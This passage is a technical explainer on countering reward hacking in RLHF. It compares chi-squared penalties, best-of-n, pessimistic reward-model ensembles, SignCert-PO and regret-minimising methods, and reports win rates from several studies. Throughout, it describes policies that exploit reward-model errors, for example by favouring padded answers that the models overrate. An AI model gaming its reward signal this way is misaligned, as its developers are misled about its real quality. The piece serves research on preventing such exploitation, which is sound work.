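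With a suitable β, the algorithm's shortfall is within a constant factor of the smallest that coverage allows any algorithm to achieve. Best-of-n cannot match this in general. The chi-squared penalty is safer than the KL penalty, and it also lets the algorithm use a number of draws roughly proportional to 1/β, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-optimal policy in the same way can require on the order of exp(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1, because that policy can multiply a response's probability by a factor that large.

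Huang, Block and colleagues tried both methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with several reference models. They used the OpenAssistant reward model, under which best-of-8,192 had made Mistral-7B less accurate than no selection. As n grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell while its proxy score kept climbing. With InferenceTimePessimism, the proxy score stopped rising at a level set by β, and accuracy did not decline. The methods differed in the same way across other tasks, reference models and reward models, and in several cases InferenceTimePessimism also had higher peak performance than best-of-n.

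These results compare chi-squared regularisation with best-of-n, so they don't show whether it beats KL regularisation. The guarantee is also only a lower bound on performance, so a run that starts above it can still get worse as N grows. The developer still has to choose β, which Huang, Block and colleagues found matters for performance. Unlike with n, though, the developer can tune β once and then use as much computing power as the budget allows.

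### Asking several reward models

A chi-squared penalty is stricter than KL about rare responses, but it treats two responses alike if they have the same score and reference probability. Training several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and checking where they disagree is one way to tell such responses apart. The models all learn from human comparisons, so they should agree on responses like those people compared and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

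There are three common ways to combine the scores. The mean ignores disagreement, the minimum trusts only the harshest member, and the third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution q but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The resulting reward is the smallest value of

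E_q[r] + β KL(q ‖ p).

This has the same form as the RLHF objective with the sign of the reward reversed, so the same derivation solves it. The adversary multiplies the probability of each reward value by exp(−r/β) and normalises, which gives

pessimistic reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

As β grows, the adversary can change less and the result approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the result is exactly

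mean − variance / (2β).

With β at 0.5, a response with a mean score of 1 gets a reward of 0.99 if its standard deviation is 0.1, and 0 if its standard deviation is 1. If the reference policy produces two such responses equally often, the KL-optimal policy for these rewards produces the first about seven times as often as the second. If both instead received the ordinary score of 1, it would produce them equally often at every β.

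This would change the result in the earlier example, where two equally rare responses both scored 1 but one was bad. At β = 0.05, the KL-optimal policy gave each about half the time. Suppose the reward models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 for the bad response and 0.1 for the good one, and are identical for the common response. The policy would then give the good response 98% of the time and the bad one almost never. If the two standard deviations were swapped, it would give the bad response 98% of the time.

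Another reason to use the coefficient 1/(2β) is that it exactly cancels the effect of normally distributed errors. If the errors in the scores of a group of responses have variance σ², the KL formula raises the group's probability by an extra factor of exp(σ²/(2β²)), and subtracting σ²/(2β) from each score removes this factor. In the earlier example where wrong answers had more variable scores than right ones, 3% of the policy's answers were correct at β = 0.2. If all the variation were error and the reward models measured it accurately, the discount would raise this to 99%.

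Interpreting the KL penalty as Bayesian inference, as Korbak and colleagues do, leads to the opposite adjustment. If we then average over the uncertainty about the reward, the signs in the formula flip and a normal distribution gives the mean *plus* variance/(2β). In the example with β at 0.5, the doubtful response would get a reward of 2 and the well-understood one 1.01. The Bayesian account therefore justifies a KL penalty but not pessimism, and can even favour responses because their rewards are uncertain.

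### Limits of the variance formula

Hahami and colleagues replace the usual score with the pessimistic reward but keep the KL penalty in the policy's objective, so their formula supplements KL. They use the same β in the penalty and the pessimistic reward, which they say is for simplicity. Oddly, this means a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further also increases the discount for uncertainty.

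The variance rule also becomes too harsh at small β when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, so the mean is 1.2.

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.64 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

No member gave a score below −2, so nothing in the ensemble supports a reward of −13. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because the rest of the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few reward models. But the variance is hard to estimate too, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

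The variance must also reflect how wrong the reward models are likely to be. Ordinary training makes this harder, because the dataset records a single win whether 51% or 99% of people would make that choice. The paper suggests recording annotators' confidence. It also mentions an alternative that needs less compute than an ensemble, a single reward model with a distribution over the weights of its last layer. It includes no experiments on whether the formula improves training.

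### When the reward models share a mistake

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its reward models make. If they all overrate padded answers by two points, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all keep that error. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same comparisons and start from similar language models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but that policies still exploited misleading features on which the reward models agreed. The minimum sometimes did worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its models were too alike.

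*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), the SignCert-PO paper, reports the most discouraging result for ensembles. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts. The reward was the mean score of three smaller reward models minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The final win rate against human-written summaries was 6.1%, compared with 21.0% for a single reward model and a KL penalty. Replacing the three reward models with larger ones gave 5.9%.

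On Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the same ensemble method reached 59.6%, so the Pythia result can't be generalised to all ensembles. Three scores are very few for estimating a spread. The team also describes tuning the other reinforcement-learning baselines, but not the strength of the ensemble's penalty. Hahami and colleagues report that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking in the experiments by Coste and colleagues that introduced these rules. Such ensembles may work well only when their members disagree about the answers that training exploits.

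### Weakening doubtful updates

Ono and colleagues start from a variant of GRPO in which each response's advantage is its score minus the average for its group. The sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, so the most harmful reward model errors are those that flip the sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip.

Let h be the features of a response in the reward model's last layer, h̄ the group's average features and A the response's advantage. The smallest change in the weights on those features that flips the sign of A has length

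Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The sign of an advantage is fragile if the advantage is small or the response is unusual for its group. The method allows for a change of size ε in the weights and multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the size of the advantage divided by the distance of the response's features from the group average. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, but the features of one are 2 units from the average and those of the other are 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. If ε is 0.15, the first advantage is multiplied by 0.7 and the second by −0.5, so the second update reverses direction at half strength.

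Such reversals are routine because the program lets the multiplier go negative and sets ε in each batch so that a chosen share of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the search, have a Δ below ε.

SignCert-PO adjusts a positive advantage A to A − ε‖h − h̄‖, a lower bound like Zhu's but one that doesn't use the reward model's training data. Zhu's penalty is small along features on which the compared responses often differed, whereas SignCert-PO treats every direction as equally uncertain. It can therefore be used with a reward model whose training data is unreleased. For a negative advantage, the adjusted value is A + ε‖h − h̄‖, which is an upper bound. A lower confidence bound would reduce the value of an unusual, low-scoring response because of its uncertainty, but SignCert-PO raises it. Together, the two adjustments discourage changing the policy on weak evidence, which is not quite the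 same as being pessimistic about rewards.

The table gives the Pythia policy's win rates at the end of training, measured with the larger reward model that also labelled the training comparisons.

| Method | Final win rate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of three, with uncertainty penalty | 6.1% |
| GRPO variant with KL penalty | 21.0% |
| BSPO (keeps the policy to responses the original model supports) | 40.4% |
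| AdvPO (uncertainty estimated from the reward model's data) | 47.0% |
| DPO | 49.2% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% |

SignCert-PO keeps the KL penalty, with the same coefficient as the baseline for this policy (0.01), and adds almost no computing time. AdvPO is closer to Zhu's method, since it measures uncertainty with a matrix built from the reward model's training data, yet it did worse. However, Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of AdvPO and BSPO because they found no public code. The reinforcement-learning methods ranked in the same order when Gemma 3, a language model from a different family, judged the summaries, though SignCert-PO's win rate fell to 43.7%.

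The team also tracked how often the reward model and the judge agreed on which of two responses from the policy was better. With the KL penalty alone, agreement fell towards 50%, the rate expected by chance, as the policy moved away from the reference, while with SignCert-PO it stayed near 60%. As with gradient regularisation, the policy had moved in a direction where the reward model was more reliable, which limiting the distance from the reference doesn't ensure by itself.

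### How good the KL baseline was

For the two smaller policies, Ono and colleagues tried six KL coefficients (0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) and kept the one with the best win rate. This is a more thorough search than most papers in this area report, but it includes no values between 0.01, which they chose for Pythia, and 0.1. A penalty can go from too weak to too strong within a tenfold range.

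Most of SignCert-PO's lead also depends on when the team measured the win rate. At its best point during training, the KL baseline reached 55.8%, against 62.1% for SignCert-PO, which reduces the lead from 39 points to about six. A developer would have needed a reliable judge to stop the baseline near that peak, at a KL divergence of around 100 nats, and avoid ending up with the 21% policy.

SignCert-PO's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller in conditions closer to a serious training run. It narrowed as the team trained the reward model on more comparisons. It was also small for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, even though the team fixed the KL coefficient for larger policies without a search. In a single run of each method, that policy won 87.3% of comparisons with the KL penalty and 89.0% with SignCert-PO.

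Periodically retraining the reward model to keep it accurate on the policy's current responses was nearly as effective as being pessimistic about its rewards. With retraining, the 1-billion-parameter KL baseline ended at 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised this to 62.3%.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

Maximising the worst-case reward can be too cautious. Suppose a familiar answer has a reward of 0.5 and an unfamiliar one has a reward somewhere between 0.4 and 1. This method selects the familiar answer, which loses 0.5 relative to the best available choice if the unfamiliar answer's reward is 1. Selecting the unfamiliar answer loses at most 0.1. This loss is called regret, and minimising the worst-case regret selects the unfamiliar answer.

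Wang, Liu and Blanchet apply this criterion to RLHF in their 2026 paper on Wasserstein robust regret. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions depends on how much probability has to move and how far, so a limit on it allows either frequent small errors or rare large ones. Their method guards against reward errors within such a limit. Like PET, it replaces the KL penalty, whereas SignCert-PO and the variance formula keep it. But the size of the limit still depends on the policy's KL divergence from the reference.
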